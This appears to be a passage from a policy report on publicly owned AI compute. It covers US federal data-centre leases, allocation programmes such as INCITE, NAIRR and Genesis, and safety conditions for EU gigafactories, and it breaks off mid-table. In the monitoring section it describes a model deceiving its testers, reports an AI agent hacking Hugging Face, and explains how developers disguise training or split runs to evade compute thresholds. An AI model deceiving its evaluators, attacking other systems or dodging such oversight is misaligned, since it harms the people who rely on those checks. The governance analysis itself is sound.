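But the government supplies more than land. Paducah has transmission lines, water and fibre connections, which the department emphasised when it announced the project. At Oak Ridge, the land beside the laboratory was also exempt from local zoning. These advantages can save time. Giving up a 1% share over ten years would reduce an operator's output by about as much as opening five weeks late. If a federal site lets a company open several months sooner than private land would, the company could give up 1% and still keep more output than it would have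 had on private land.

Supporters of a public share could also cite oil royalties, though the comparison is weak. Companies that drill on federal land pay the government at least 12.5% of the value of the oil they produce, but the public owned that oil before they extracted it. A data centre's output comes from chips and electricity that private companies pay for.

The main argument against lease conditions is that they drive developers away. Portsmouth offers some support for this, because SB Energy already controls a much larger area next to the federal land. If the department had demanded a tenth of all the computing done on its 189 acres, the company might have put its machines on the adjacent land instead. The government could then have had more difficulty getting the power plants and cleanup it wanted.

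At Oak Ridge, however, the department required domestic ownership, security reviews, restoration bonds and approval of any transfer, and companies still submitted proposals. Their interest suggests that developers will accept demanding terms for a good site. It does not show how much computing time they would give up, because the department asked them only to discuss providing it and rejected the proposals before signing anything.

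A company would also factor the cost of a public share into its offer. It might propose a lower rent, pay less for cleanup or ask for more federal support. The public would gain only if the computing time was worth more to it than what it gave up in return. Cash is more flexible, but rent paid to the Treasury funds research computing only if Congress approves the spending.

Another practical difficulty is that the department's lease is with the developer, who may not own the chips. At Portsmouth, SB Energy will own the building, Nvidia will supply the chips and OpenAI will be the tenant. SB Energy can't hand over computing time on machines it doesn't control. The department would have to require the developer to put an obligation to provide that time in the tenant's contract before the tenant signed. It is probably too late to do this for the capacity OpenAI has already rented at Portsmouth.

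The best term to ask for in future leases would be an option for the government to buy a share of the computing time, say 1%, at the lowest price any large customer pays. The operator would lose little if the government never used the option, and would receive a commercial price if it did. The department could include the option in the solicitation so that every bidder allowed for it. The department would still need money from Congress to buy the time, and rules for deciding who received it. An option at a market price should also be easier to combine with a federal loan than free computing would be, though the department's lawyers would have to check each case.

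### Safety conditions in a lease

As a landlord, the government could also require its tenants to let it test powerful models before release. The threat of losing a site worth tens of billions of dollars would give a company a strong reason to comply. But the condition would cover only work done on federal land. A developer could train its most dangerous model at a private site and use the federal site to serve customers, or train a single model across several sites, making it hard to tell which conditions applied.

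A lease is better suited to requirements about the building than to duties to test models. The government can check fences, locks, network connections and who has access to the machines, and a company cannot move these protections without moving the machines. Biden's principle on security at AI laboratories could therefore return as a lease condition without much difficulty. Testing duties make more sense in a law that applies to every large developer, wherever it rents its chips.

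The strongest objection to security and testing conditions is that they could slow a project down. A security plan that the company and the department agree on before construction adds little delay. But if officials could stop a training run whenever they were dissatisfied with a test, lenders would face a risk that is hard to price, and might charge more or refuse to lend. Fixed deadlines and published standards for any test would reduce that risk.

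### Who can check the deals

Congress has the most power over future leases. It can change the leasing laws, require a public computing share, hold hearings or ask for the contracts. The Oak Ridge request warned bidders that the department might give their financial information to congressional committees. Congress also controls the money for any computing time the government buys.

Auditors can examine whether the government got a fair return. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could compare the rents at each site and check whether promised payments arrived. The department's inspector general can investigate fraud and waste. Both could examine documents that the public cannot see. Journalists and researchers can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the department may withhold trade secrets and confidential financial details,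 which could include much of the pricing information they want.

Trump's order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and the Department of Energy told Oak Ridge bidders that they could not appeal its decisions on foreign influence. Because leasing out land is not a purchase of goods or services, losing bidders generally cannot file a procurement protest with the Government Accountability Office. They might still ask a federal court to review whether the department acted lawfully.

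Neighbours and environmental groups can challenge a lease if the department fails to study the lease's environmental effects properly. Their chances have fallen since the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that judges should defer substantially to agencies on environmental reviews. Even a successful case would concern water, air or wildlife and would not give scientists computing time.

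## How publicly owned US computers are shared

Outside users can apply for time on the supercomputers that the US government owns, whereas the known land deals give scientists no way to apply for computing time. Most outside users pay nothing. The Department of Energy's laboratories have most of this supercomputing capacity. On the largest machines, researchers ask for about twice as many hours as they get. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). NAIRR provides smaller amounts of computing to many more people. The Genesis Mission's new platform is so far open only to teams with a Genesis research award.

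### INCITE and the largest machines

The department's main programme for outside users is INCITE, short for Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment. Up to 60% of the hours on the department's leading machines go to INCITE, 30% to a second competition called ALCC, and 10% to the directors of the computing centres to award as they see fit (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026, *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*).

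Researchers from universities, companies, laboratories and government agencies can apply to INCITE, regardless of who funds their work or where they are based. Their proposals explain, in up to 15 pages, the science and why a smaller machine would not be enough. They must also include test results showing that their software runs efficiently at the scale they request. New proposals for 2027 were due on 15 June 2026, with decisions planned for November and a start on 1 February 2027, so successful teams wait more than seven months after the deadline for computing time.

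Panels of outside scientists judge the proposals, and staff at the computing centres check whether each team's software is ready. According to INCITE, potential impact counts most. A committee of the centres' directors and managers then chooses the projects, subject to the department's approval. A rejected team can appeal over a procedural error, but not over the panel's opinion of its science.

For 2026, INCITE received 142 proposals and made 75 awards. It accepted 19 of the 20 teams seeking to renew a project and 56 of the 122 new applicants (46%). The hours in the table are node-hours.

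| Machine | Node-hours requested | Node-hours awarded | Share of requested hours awarded | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (Oak Ridge) | 82 million | 37 million | 45% | 700,000 |
| Aurora (Argonne) | 53 million | 29.3 million | 55% | 780,000 |
| Polaris (Argonne) | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | 36% | 150,000 |

Reviewers considered 88% of the proposals, about 125, good enough to deserve time, but roughly 50 of those got none. More capacity would therefore go to good projects straight away. However, INCITE no longer offers Polaris for 2027, so applicants have fewer machines to choose from.

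The median Frontier award is enough to run 80 nodes for a year or the whole machine for three days. Each node has four GPUs, so the award comes to 2.8 million GPU-hours, 56 times the maximum award in EuroHPC's Fast Lane. But Frontier's GPUs are old, and each is about 40% as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic common in AI. The award is therefore equivalent to about 1.1 million H100-hours, worth $2.2 million at $2 an hour. The whole machine is equivalent to about 15,000 H100s, which is less than JUPITER's capacity.

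INCITE reserves 10% of its computing time for researchers who are within ten years of their PhD and have never led an INCITE project. For 2026, 13 of the 37 such researchers who applied succeeded, a rate of 35% compared with 53% overall. They received 16% of the time, more than the 10% reserved, so most of them probably would have succeeded without the reserve.

Users who want to keep their results proprietary pay the full cost of their computing. All users must report progress each quarter, answer an annual survey and acknowledge the programme in publications. INCITE also reviews multi-year projects every year before renewing them, and publishes each project's leader, its purpose and the hours it received. For example, INCITE (2026) lists a nuclear physics project with a million node-hours on Frontier and 1.2 million on Aurora. Outsiders can use these records to see which institutions and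 fields benefit from each award.

Companies win large amounts of computing time in this competition. OLCF (2026), the computing centre at Oak Ridge, reports awards of 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora to Qubit Pharmaceuticals and 1.1 million on Frontier to Type One Energy, a fusion company. Several winning projects build AI models, including a University of Michigan project for materials science.

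But most of the examples use AI as a tool for another science. Researchers who study AI itself can apply, and a separate panel on data and AI may review their proposals, but INCITE may not suit them. For example, a team that wants to train 50 small language models and compare their behaviour can usually do so on an ordinary cluster, and INCITE directs such requests elsewhere.

### Smaller awards from the same laboratories

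The second competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), gives more weight to the government's priorities. The Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals* favours risky projects with large potential benefits that serve the department's mission, respond to national emergencies or bring in new users. Outside experts review the proposals, but programme managers from across the department choose the winners. For the year from July 2026, ALCC had an estimated 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora, plus smaller amounts on Polaris and on Perlmutter, a machine in Berkeley.

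A year earlier, the Department of Energy (2025) awarded over 38 million node-hours to 56 ALCC projects. The average award, about 680,000 node-hours, is close to INCITE's median, although the department describes ALCC awards as small to medium. The projects were based at 14 universities, 10 laboratories and eight companies, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

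ALCC also takes back some unused hours during the year, on 1 November and 1 March, and gives them to other projects. The rule reduces waste but is harder on newcomers, who often need the first few months to get their software working.

| | INCITE | ALCC | Director's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time | Up to 60% | 10–30% | 10% |
| Who chooses | Managers of the computing centres, after peer review | The department's programme managers, after peer review | The director of each centre |
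| When to apply | Once a year | Once a year | Any time |
| Time to a decision | About 5 months | About 4 months | No fixed timetable |
| Usual size in node-hours | 500,000 to 2 million | Smaller, with a cap on requests | Up to thousands |

Little computing time is discretionary, but it is important because INCITE applicants need test results, and the best way to get them is to run their software on the machine itself. Berrill and colleagues advise teams to request discretionary time at least two months before the INCITE deadline, so a newcomer who starts in April might not run a large project until the following February.

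University researchers with more modest needs can use ACCESS, an NSF-funded programme that shares out time on supercomputers at American research centres. US-based graduate students can lead projects in any field. Reviewers examine larger requests more closely.

### The National AI Research Resource

NAIRR is the US programme closest in purpose to the EU's free access for researchers. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, combining government computers with contributions from companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to end in January 2026. NSF announced a permanent operations centre for the programme on 1 September 2026 (GovExec, 2026).

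The San Diego Supercomputer Center runs the operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre's tasks include training users, coordinating the organisations that contribute computing, and building a single website where researchers can find and request resources (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). NAIRR's goals include work on the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI, so research on AI itself fits better in NAIRR than in INCITE.

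During the NAIRR pilot, applicants had to be based at a US university, non-profit organisation or government body, or at a small company with a federal grant. They submitted a short description of their project and the computing it needed. Compute is awarded monthly, separately from NSF's competitions for research money, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). The monthly cycle suits fast-moving AI research better than INCITE's yearly round.

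The awards are much smaller than INCITE's. Nvidia offered researchers at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews (*美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉*, 2026). Each server has eight GPUs, so the minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours, less than half of EuroHPC's Fast Lane maximum. That is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one.

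The pilot grew quickly. CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reported more than 400 research teams in 2025. A year later, Bruch put the number at about 900, but that figure includes educators, some of whom needed computing only for a class. NSF counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners.

Further growth depends on what those partners and other agencies contribute. NSF is giving the permanent operations centre $35 million over five years, but the money can't pay for research or new infrastructure, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Even if it could, $7 million a year would run only about 400 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each. By comparison, a federal task force proposed in 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion on NAIRR over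 six years, most of it on computing and other resources.

Relying on donated computing has other drawbacks. A company can reduce its contribution when chips are scarce, which is when researchers need help most. It may also donate credits for its own cloud, so users build their projects around its tools. The arrangement is most awkward for researchers who study the donors' products. A group looking for dangerous behaviour in a company's models would be better off using a government machine than that company's credits.

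The CREATE AI Act, which NAIRR's supporters in Congress reintroduced in 2025, would establish the programme in law and define who may use it. The law would make it harder for a future NSF director to close NAIRR, but it wouldn't supply computing time unless Congress also appropriated money each year.

NSF is also paying for regional capacity. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the agency will support 10 hubs at first and encourage them to connect to national AI resources. If NSF divided the $100 million equally among them, each would get $10 million, enough to buy a useful cluster for a group of universities that have none, but not one for training very large models.

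### The Genesis Mission's platform

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. Its platform links supercomputers, data and AI models, and users log in through the American Science Cloud.

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) says that more than 15 federal agencies will use the platform. The agencies are also contributing research awards, datasets and laboratories, so the $5 billion in the title is not a budget for computing alone.

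Access has widened slowly. In May 2026, only the department's own laboratories could log in, according to Childers (2026), in *Intro to AmSC for HEP*. In July, the department chose the first 278 research projects, involving 342 institutions. American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* limits access to teams in the first phase of the awards, and each team must also have a separate request approved. The project's leader has to fill in a questionnaire about what the team needs, wait for approval, open an account and then admit each member. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research* describes all 342 institutions as having access to the platform, which is broader than this procedure allows.

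A team therefore has to win a research award before it can ask for computing. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) sets out the terms:

- A US university, company, non-profit or Energy Department laboratory must lead the team, and foreign institutions can take part only as members.
- First-phase teams need partners from at least two of three groups: the department's laboratories, industry, and universities or non-profits.
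- A first-phase award pays $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and a second-phase award roughly $6 million to $15 million over three years.
- Companies must cover at least 20% of the cost of their own research, and half the cost of demonstration or commercial work.

After six months, the department decides which first-phase projects may compete for a larger award, and it expects only a small fraction to win one.

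Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). In that announcement, the department described the response as the largest to any funding opportunity in its history but did not state how many teams applied, so we can't calculate a success rate to compare with INCITE's. In October, the department added 12 second-phase projects worth $159 million in total. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects.

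Because Genesis ties computing to research money, its teams can hire people to use the computing time they receive. INCITE, by contrast, can award a million node-hours to a team that has no money to hire anyone. Since April 2026, the department can also consider whether enough computing is available when it chooses Genesis projects. But researchers whose money comes from a foundation, or whose questions fall outside the department's 21 topics, cannot get computing time through Genesis. Most of those topics concern energy, physics, materials and manufacturing, and only a few concern AI itself.

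First-phase teams can count on access to finished AI models, including commercial frontier models, through the platform's Model Access Gateway, according to CDO Magazine. The July announcement also promised time on the laboratories' supercomputers, but the user guide mentions only the gateway for first-phase projects. The gateway may be enough for a chemist who wants an AI agent to plan experiments, but it is little help to someone who needs to change how a model is trained.

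The American Science Cloud's leadership includes an Industry Council with members such as Amazon's cloud division, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These suppliers could all profit from what the platform buys, so they have the same conflict of interest as a chip maker in a gigafactory consortium.

### Machines that companies help to pay for

The Department of Energy used to buy its leading supercomputers outright, but for some of the newest, companies are providing equipment or capital in return for part of the computing time. The department's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) lists three such machines: Lux, a partnership with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice, both partnerships with Nvidia and Oracle's cloud business.

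AMD put the public and private investment in Lux and a later Oak Ridge machine called Discovery at about $1 billion. When the department announced that partnership in October 2025, an official told Reuters that the companies would provide the machines and the capital, the department would host them, and both sides would share the computing power. Neither that statement nor the department's March 2026 timeline, which names the partners for each machine, specifies how much computing time the companies get.

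Solstice is so large that the size of its public share matters a great deal. Nvidia plans for it to have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs at Argonne, equivalent to up to 250,000 H100s at the ratio Epoch AI uses for the B300. That is two and a half times the minimum for a large gigafactory at full size. Ten per cent of Solstice would be about as powerful as JUPITER, and 4% would exceed all the compute that INCITE allocates on Frontier. Equinox, with 10,000 GPUs, was due first, in the first half of 2026.

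The arrangement appeals to the government because it is fast. Buying a leading supercomputer normally takes years from the first specification to the first users, and Congress has to fund it along the way. A company that brings its own chips can install them much sooner. In return, it gets a site with power and cooling, and a prestigious scientific customer. Scientists also benefit from newer hardware than they would otherwise have, since Frontier's GPUs are five years old.

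The public may give up more than it realises. Electricity and space at a national laboratory are valuable, and a company that used most of a machine for its own customers would have something close to a private data centre on government land. That could still be a good deal, but outsiders need to see the terms to judge it. Knowing each side's share of the hours wouldn't be enough, because half the hours are worth much less to scientists if the company can always go first or if they never get the whole machine for a single large run. The department could publish the split, the priority rules and the value of what each side contributes without revealing chip prices.

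It is also unclear who awards the public hours on the three partnership machines. INCITE, the usual competition, doesn't yet cover them, since its 2027 call offers only Frontier and Aurora. If the department keeps their public time for Genesis projects, scientists outside the mission will compete for time on the older computers.

### Whether public computing time changes who does AI research

Surveys support the claim that many academics are short of compute. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower, and only a tenth could use H100s. The sample is small, and researchers frustrated with their computing may have been more likely to respond.

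The same team worked out that academics could use more efficient training to reproduce a billion-parameter model on four GPUs in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. The more efficient method takes less than half the GPU time, but models hundreds of times bigger remain out of reach.

By contrast, an earlier survey of more than 400 AI researchers found that more of them felt held back by a lack of skilled people than by a lack of computing. Micah Musser and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported the results in *"The Main Resource Is the Human"* (2023). The results may be out of date, since the cost of training leading models has risen enormously, but they still suggest that free computing time is of little use to a group without engineers who know how to use it.

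*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, looked at published research instead. It found that academic-only teams had become rarer in the areas that need the most compute, especially work on large general-purpose models. This is stronger evidence that the shortage affects what gets studied. But companies also attracted many of the best researchers over the same period, and higher salaries could have caused part of the decline even if universities had owned plenty of chips.

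None of this establishes that public allocations reverse the trend. NAIRR's figures show that it has reached about 900 teams and educators in all 50 states, but one project per state would be enough to cover all 50. The number of teams is also a poor measure of the amount of computing. If each had received Nvidia's minimum of 23,000 GPU-hours, the 900 would have had about 21 million GPU-hours in total over two and a half years. Seven or eight median INCITE awards on Frontier provide as many GPU-hours, though Frontier's chips are slower.

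Counting the papers that users publish has a similar weakness. Programmes choose strong applicants, who would probably have published anyway, and some could have rented a cloud server or borrowed a colleague's cluster. To measure the effect of the computing time, an evaluator needs to compare users with similar researchers who did not receive it.

INCITE could already support such a comparison, because its panels rank the proposals and dozens of good ones are rejected every year. An evaluator could spend three years following the teams just above and just below the cut-off, comparing what they published, which models they released and whether their members stayed in academic research. The groups would be small, so the evaluator would have to combine several years of results, and some rejected teams would get computing time through ALCC instead. NAIRR could run a cleaner test by drawing lots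 among applicants whom reviewers rate equally. Some applicants have to be turned down anyway when computing time is short, and a lottery would show what the winners gained.

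## Safety and security conditions on the use of public compute

A compute provider can measure how much computing time a customer uses and can usually tell training from inference, but it cannot tell from those measurements what data a model was trained on or what the finished model can do. A public provider could therefore check large training runs mostly by itself, though it would need the customer's cooperation to check compliance with rules about a model's safety. The published rules for EU gigafactories give much more detail about who the customers are and how secure the site is than about what customers run.

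### What a provider can observe

Governments already require banks to identify their customers, keep records and block some transactions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar duties for companies that rent out compute. These companies would secure their machines, keep records of large customers, check what those customers report and cut off any that break the rules.

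Providers already hold most of the records. They know from billing and basic hardware data how many chips a customer used and for how long, so they can estimate the number of operations. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably also recognise large-scale training from such data. Providers would need access to the customer's code and data to check what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

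Training is recognisable from its power use because thousands of chips work in step. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training runs that stay near full power for days or months, except when many chips pause together and the site's power use falls towards 20–25% within seconds. Power use during inference varies more randomly because it depends on when users send requests.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested how well a physical sensor can distinguish between AI training, inference and other computing. They used a coil that senses electric current to record 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their method separated the three categories with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Because the sensor needs no help from the operator, who could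 fake the chip's own readings, it is most useful to a government that wants to check on an operator.

At a site with 1,000 inference jobs and 10 large training runs, a test with 97% accuracy could wrongly flag up to 30 inference jobs, three times the number of real training runs. The operator should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask questions. Taking more samples would reduce random errors, but some programs might be mistaken for training every time.

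Customers may also try to hide what they are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier developed with data from 152 workloads, including 59 training runs disguised as inference or non-AI work. The classifier uses measurements that do not slow the chips down. An earlier method that the paper cites recognised inference with 87–93% accuracy but made programs take 13 to 54 times as long.

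Shared sites are harder to monitor from outside. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a large training run that shares an electricity meter with smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, whose power use can follow a similar rhythm. A gigafactory's operator can avoid this problem by measuring each customer's power use separately. But if a cloud company rents a block of chips and shares it among its own customers, the operator may see only their combined power use.

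### When a training run reaches the AI Act's threshold

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to identify models that may need extra safeguards. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The law then classes it as a model with systemic risk, meaning it could cause serious harm on a large scale.

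Suppose a research group used all of the roughly 4,570 chips that public money might buy at one large gigafactory in Phase 1. At 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100, about 40% of the chip's peak speed, the calculation is:

- 4,570 chips × 4×10¹⁴ = 1.83×10¹⁸ operations per second
- 10²⁵ ÷ 1.83×10¹⁸ = 5.5 million seconds, or about 63 days.

If less efficient software ran at only 3×10¹⁴ operations per second, the run would take 84 days to reach the threshold, though larger machines would reach it much sooner.

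| Machine or share, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| EU's half of the Phase 1 purchase at a large site: 2,285 | 127 days |
| Whole public purchase at that site: 4,570 | 63 days |
| JUPITER: 24,000 | 12 days |
| Large gigafactory in Phase 1: 40,000 | 7 days |
| Large gigafactory at full size: 100,000 | 3 days |

A run of this size takes about 6.9 million H100-hours, worth €14 million at €2 an hour. Few current awards are close to that size. A median INCITE award on Frontier provides about 16% of the operations required, and the largest Fast Lane award would provide less than 1% even if all its GPUs were H100s.

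The European Commission's *Article 51* page, based on the version of the law dated 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵. The Commission can change it by a delegated act, without a new law. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Dozens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. A gigafactory contract should therefore refer to the threshold in force at the time of a run.

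The legal duties fall on the model's developer, not the owner of the chips. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. Unless this argument succeeds, it must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluations had only 36 staff. Reports from compute providers could help such a small team decide which developers to contact.

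A public provider could also set conditions for models that the Act may not cover. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may still cover a model they keep in-house. A university that trains a model only to study it probably has a better claim to the exemption than such a company. EuroHPC could ask for a report on every large run it supports, whether or not the developer plans to release the model.

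### How developers can stay below a compute threshold

A developer could train a model for 32 days on 4,570 chips at one gigafactory, then copy the unfinished model to a second site and train it for another 32 days. The legal threshold applies to the total, so the model would still pass 10²⁵ operations, but each operator would see only about half of them. Heim and colleagues recommended standard reports across providers to stop developers from avoiding the rules this way. EuroHPC could add up a project's public compute time at all seven gigafactories, but it would not know what the project rents privately.

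A lower reporting threshold would catch many of these splits. At 10²⁴ operations, the 4,570 chips would trigger a report after about six days, and a developer would have to divide a 10²⁵ run among more than ten providers to avoid one. It would also create more paperwork for ordinary science. A median INCITE award on Frontier would exceed this threshold if a team used all of it to train one model.

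Inference is a bigger problem for any threshold based on training. A developer can stop training below 10²⁵ and make up for some of the missing training with the longer inference that Ord described. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation, and that measurements may become less able to distinguish the two. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model spends much of its training generating answers for software to score.

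The number of parameters is a poor proxy for training compute. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or fragment of text. Training a model with 400 billion parameters, all active, on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 3.6×10²⁵ operations. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parameters are active for each token. If 40 billion of the 400 billion were active, training on the same number of tokens would take 3.6×10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold.

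In June 2026, the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). A 2.5% share of JUPITER alone would provide about 7.6×10²⁴ operations over the year. EuroHPC's other machines add to that total, so EUROPA could pass 10²⁵ operations if it used the whole award efficiently.

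### What a provider could require

The table compares six possible conditions by what a provider could check and what they would cost users.

| Condition | What the provider can observe | What it must take on trust | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting large training runs | Chips, hours and estimated operations | The model's purpose and any training elsewhere | Reveals the scale and timing of a project, with little delay |
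| Safety evaluation | Little, unless the customer gives access to the model | That the tested model is the one the developer releases | Outsiders see an unreleased model, and testing may take weeks |
| Limits on hazardous uses | The stated purpose and some network traffic | What the code and data are really for | Reviewers see sensitive plans, and approval takes longer |
| Protection of model weights | Its own buildings, accounts, storage and network | The customer's staff, passwords and other copies | Slower transfers and tighter limits on who can log in |
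| Incident reporting | Break-ins and attacks that pass through its network | Dangerous behaviour that only the developer sees | Reveals faults, but does not delay the run |
| Suspension of access | Whether the customer's jobs have stopped | That the customer is not continuing elsewhere | Lost time, and an investigation of private work |

Reporting is the easiest condition to add, because applicants for large awards already describe their project and how much computing it needs. INCITE publishes much of this information once it has made an award. EuroHPC's minimum requirements for gigafactories do not include reporting to the operator when a training run passes a threshold. Under Executive Order 14110, the US had begun to build a system for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January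 2025.

The clearest EU example of a safety condition on a large award comes from the competition that EUROPA won. The Italian supercomputing centre Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* lists full alignment with the AI Act and open weights (the model's trained parameters) as requirements. The Act would require an evaluation if the model counted as a systemic risk. Smaller awards have lighter terms. EuroHPC JU's general commitments for AI factory users cover only publicity and reporting, though individual calls can add more.

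Before training, evaluators can examine only the plan and earlier models. After training, they can examine the model itself, but they have to test an open model before its release because nobody can recall published weights. A provider could withhold the last part of an award until an independent evaluator has tested the model. Leaving the 4,570 chips idle during a two-week test would waste about €3 million of computing time, so the operator should give them to other users in the meantime.

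Limits on hazardous uses depend mainly on reviewing projects in advance, because a model that helps design vaccines can use the same amount of power as one that helps design toxins, and both may take far fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. Oak Ridge's computing centre has long barred users from developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its machines. For gigafactories, EuroHPC JU allows research with both civilian and military uses, but requires stronger physical and cyber security in line with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. These security requirements protect the research from outsiders but do not determine whether it should be done.

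Protecting model weights is the condition that depends most on the provider. Heim and colleagues judged that providers' usual security, combined with the customer's own, is probably enough against opportunistic attackers but not against skilled and persistent ones. EuroHPC JU asks bidders to describe encryption across the platform, key management and a plan for resisting attacks by future quantum computers. It rejects bids that score below 9 out of 15 for service quality, which includes security. Strong protection is worth the inconvenience for a dangerous model that its developer means to keep private. For an open model such as EUROPA's, the main risk is that someone steals the weights before safety testing is finished.

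Providers and developers notice different incidents. Under NIS2, cloud and data-centre companies must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant security incident. This covers a break-in at a gigafactory, but may not cover a case where a customer's model deceives its testers. Under the AI Act, the developer must report serious incidents if its model poses a systemic risk. Some incidents concern both companies. According to Stan, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, shortly before the Commission's new powers took effect. A provider might detect such an attack in its network traffic before the developer does, and it should have to tell the developer and the regulator at once.

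Providers should suspend access in steps. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could reduce a customer's computing or stop one job before closing the account. A training run can resume from a saved copy, so a pause delays the work but need not destroy it. Pausing a run on 4,570 chips costs about €220,000 in computing per day. Some services give themselves wide discretion to suspend users. AIODP, a European platform for AI researchers, can do so under its terms if it believes they have broken its rules, which include complying with the AI Act. For a run worth millions, users should also get written reasons and a quick review by someone other than the operator.

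The gigafactory regulation requires the hosting agreement to provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the EU, but it does not give the Public Governance Body a vote on individual training runs. EuroHPC could use the agreement to require reports and allow suspension. These terms would also have to bind cloud companies that rent part of the site, or their customers would face weaker rules than the site's other users.

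### Whether public users should face stricter conditions

The best argument for stricter conditions is that users get public compute for free. A training run of 10²⁵ operations is worth about €14 million, so it is reasonable to ask for a safety evaluation in return. Public programmes also review large projects before awarding time, so they can add safety questions more easily than a commercial cloud company can. Their experience could show lawmakers which conditions are practical before lawmakers impose them on private providers.

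But a model is equally dangerous whether it was trained on public or private chips. As with federal leases, testing duties therefore fit better in a law that covers every large developer, such as the AI Act. Conditions that apply only to public compute would burden universities and small companies while leaving out the largest developers, which own data centres or rent private ones on long contracts.

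A related objection is that risky work would move elsewhere. Heim and colleagues argued that their scheme needs wide international adoption, because AI developers could otherwise go to countries with weaker oversight. A gigafactory customer could stay in the same country and rent from an ordinary data centre. The work would then continue, but the public provider would no longer have records of it.

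The number of customers who would leave depends on how burdensome the conditions are and what customers would lose by leaving. A commercial customer already pays full price, so a two-week delay might be enough to make it switch to a private provider. A research group with free compute time would need to raise €14 million to do the same run privately, so it would probably accept the delay. A developer that plans to offer its model in the EU would still be subject to the AI Act if it moved to a private provider.

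Public providers should ask more of users who get free computing time than of commercial customers. Every large customer could report its training runs, which takes little effort and helps regulators track total computing use across sites. Providers could make the largest free awards conditional on independent evaluations beyond what the law requires. Operators would also need the power to stop an obvious attack or weapons project, regardless of who was paying.

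Even for free users, conditions that are too broad could stop useful work. Some safety researchers train models to deceive or hide abilities in order to test ways of detecting this. A blanket ban on dangerous capabilities would exclude these researchers, and many could not afford to move to a private provider. Reviewers should be able to approve such projects with extra security, such as limited network access and no release of the weights.

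## What current law allows across borders

An American company can help build an EU gigafactory, sell it chips and rent time on it, but it needs a base in Europe or an associated country to use the computing time the EU buys. European scientists can win free time on the largest US government machines, though they cannot apply to NAIRR from Europe. In the EU, eligibility depends mostly on where an organisation is based. American laboratories also check the citizenship of each person who will log in.

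### Four roles in a gigafactory

Article 12b of the gigafactory regulation sets separate rules for joining a consortium, supplying it, buying its computing time commercially, and using the computing time the EU has bought.

| Role | Who is eligible | Provision | A company based in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
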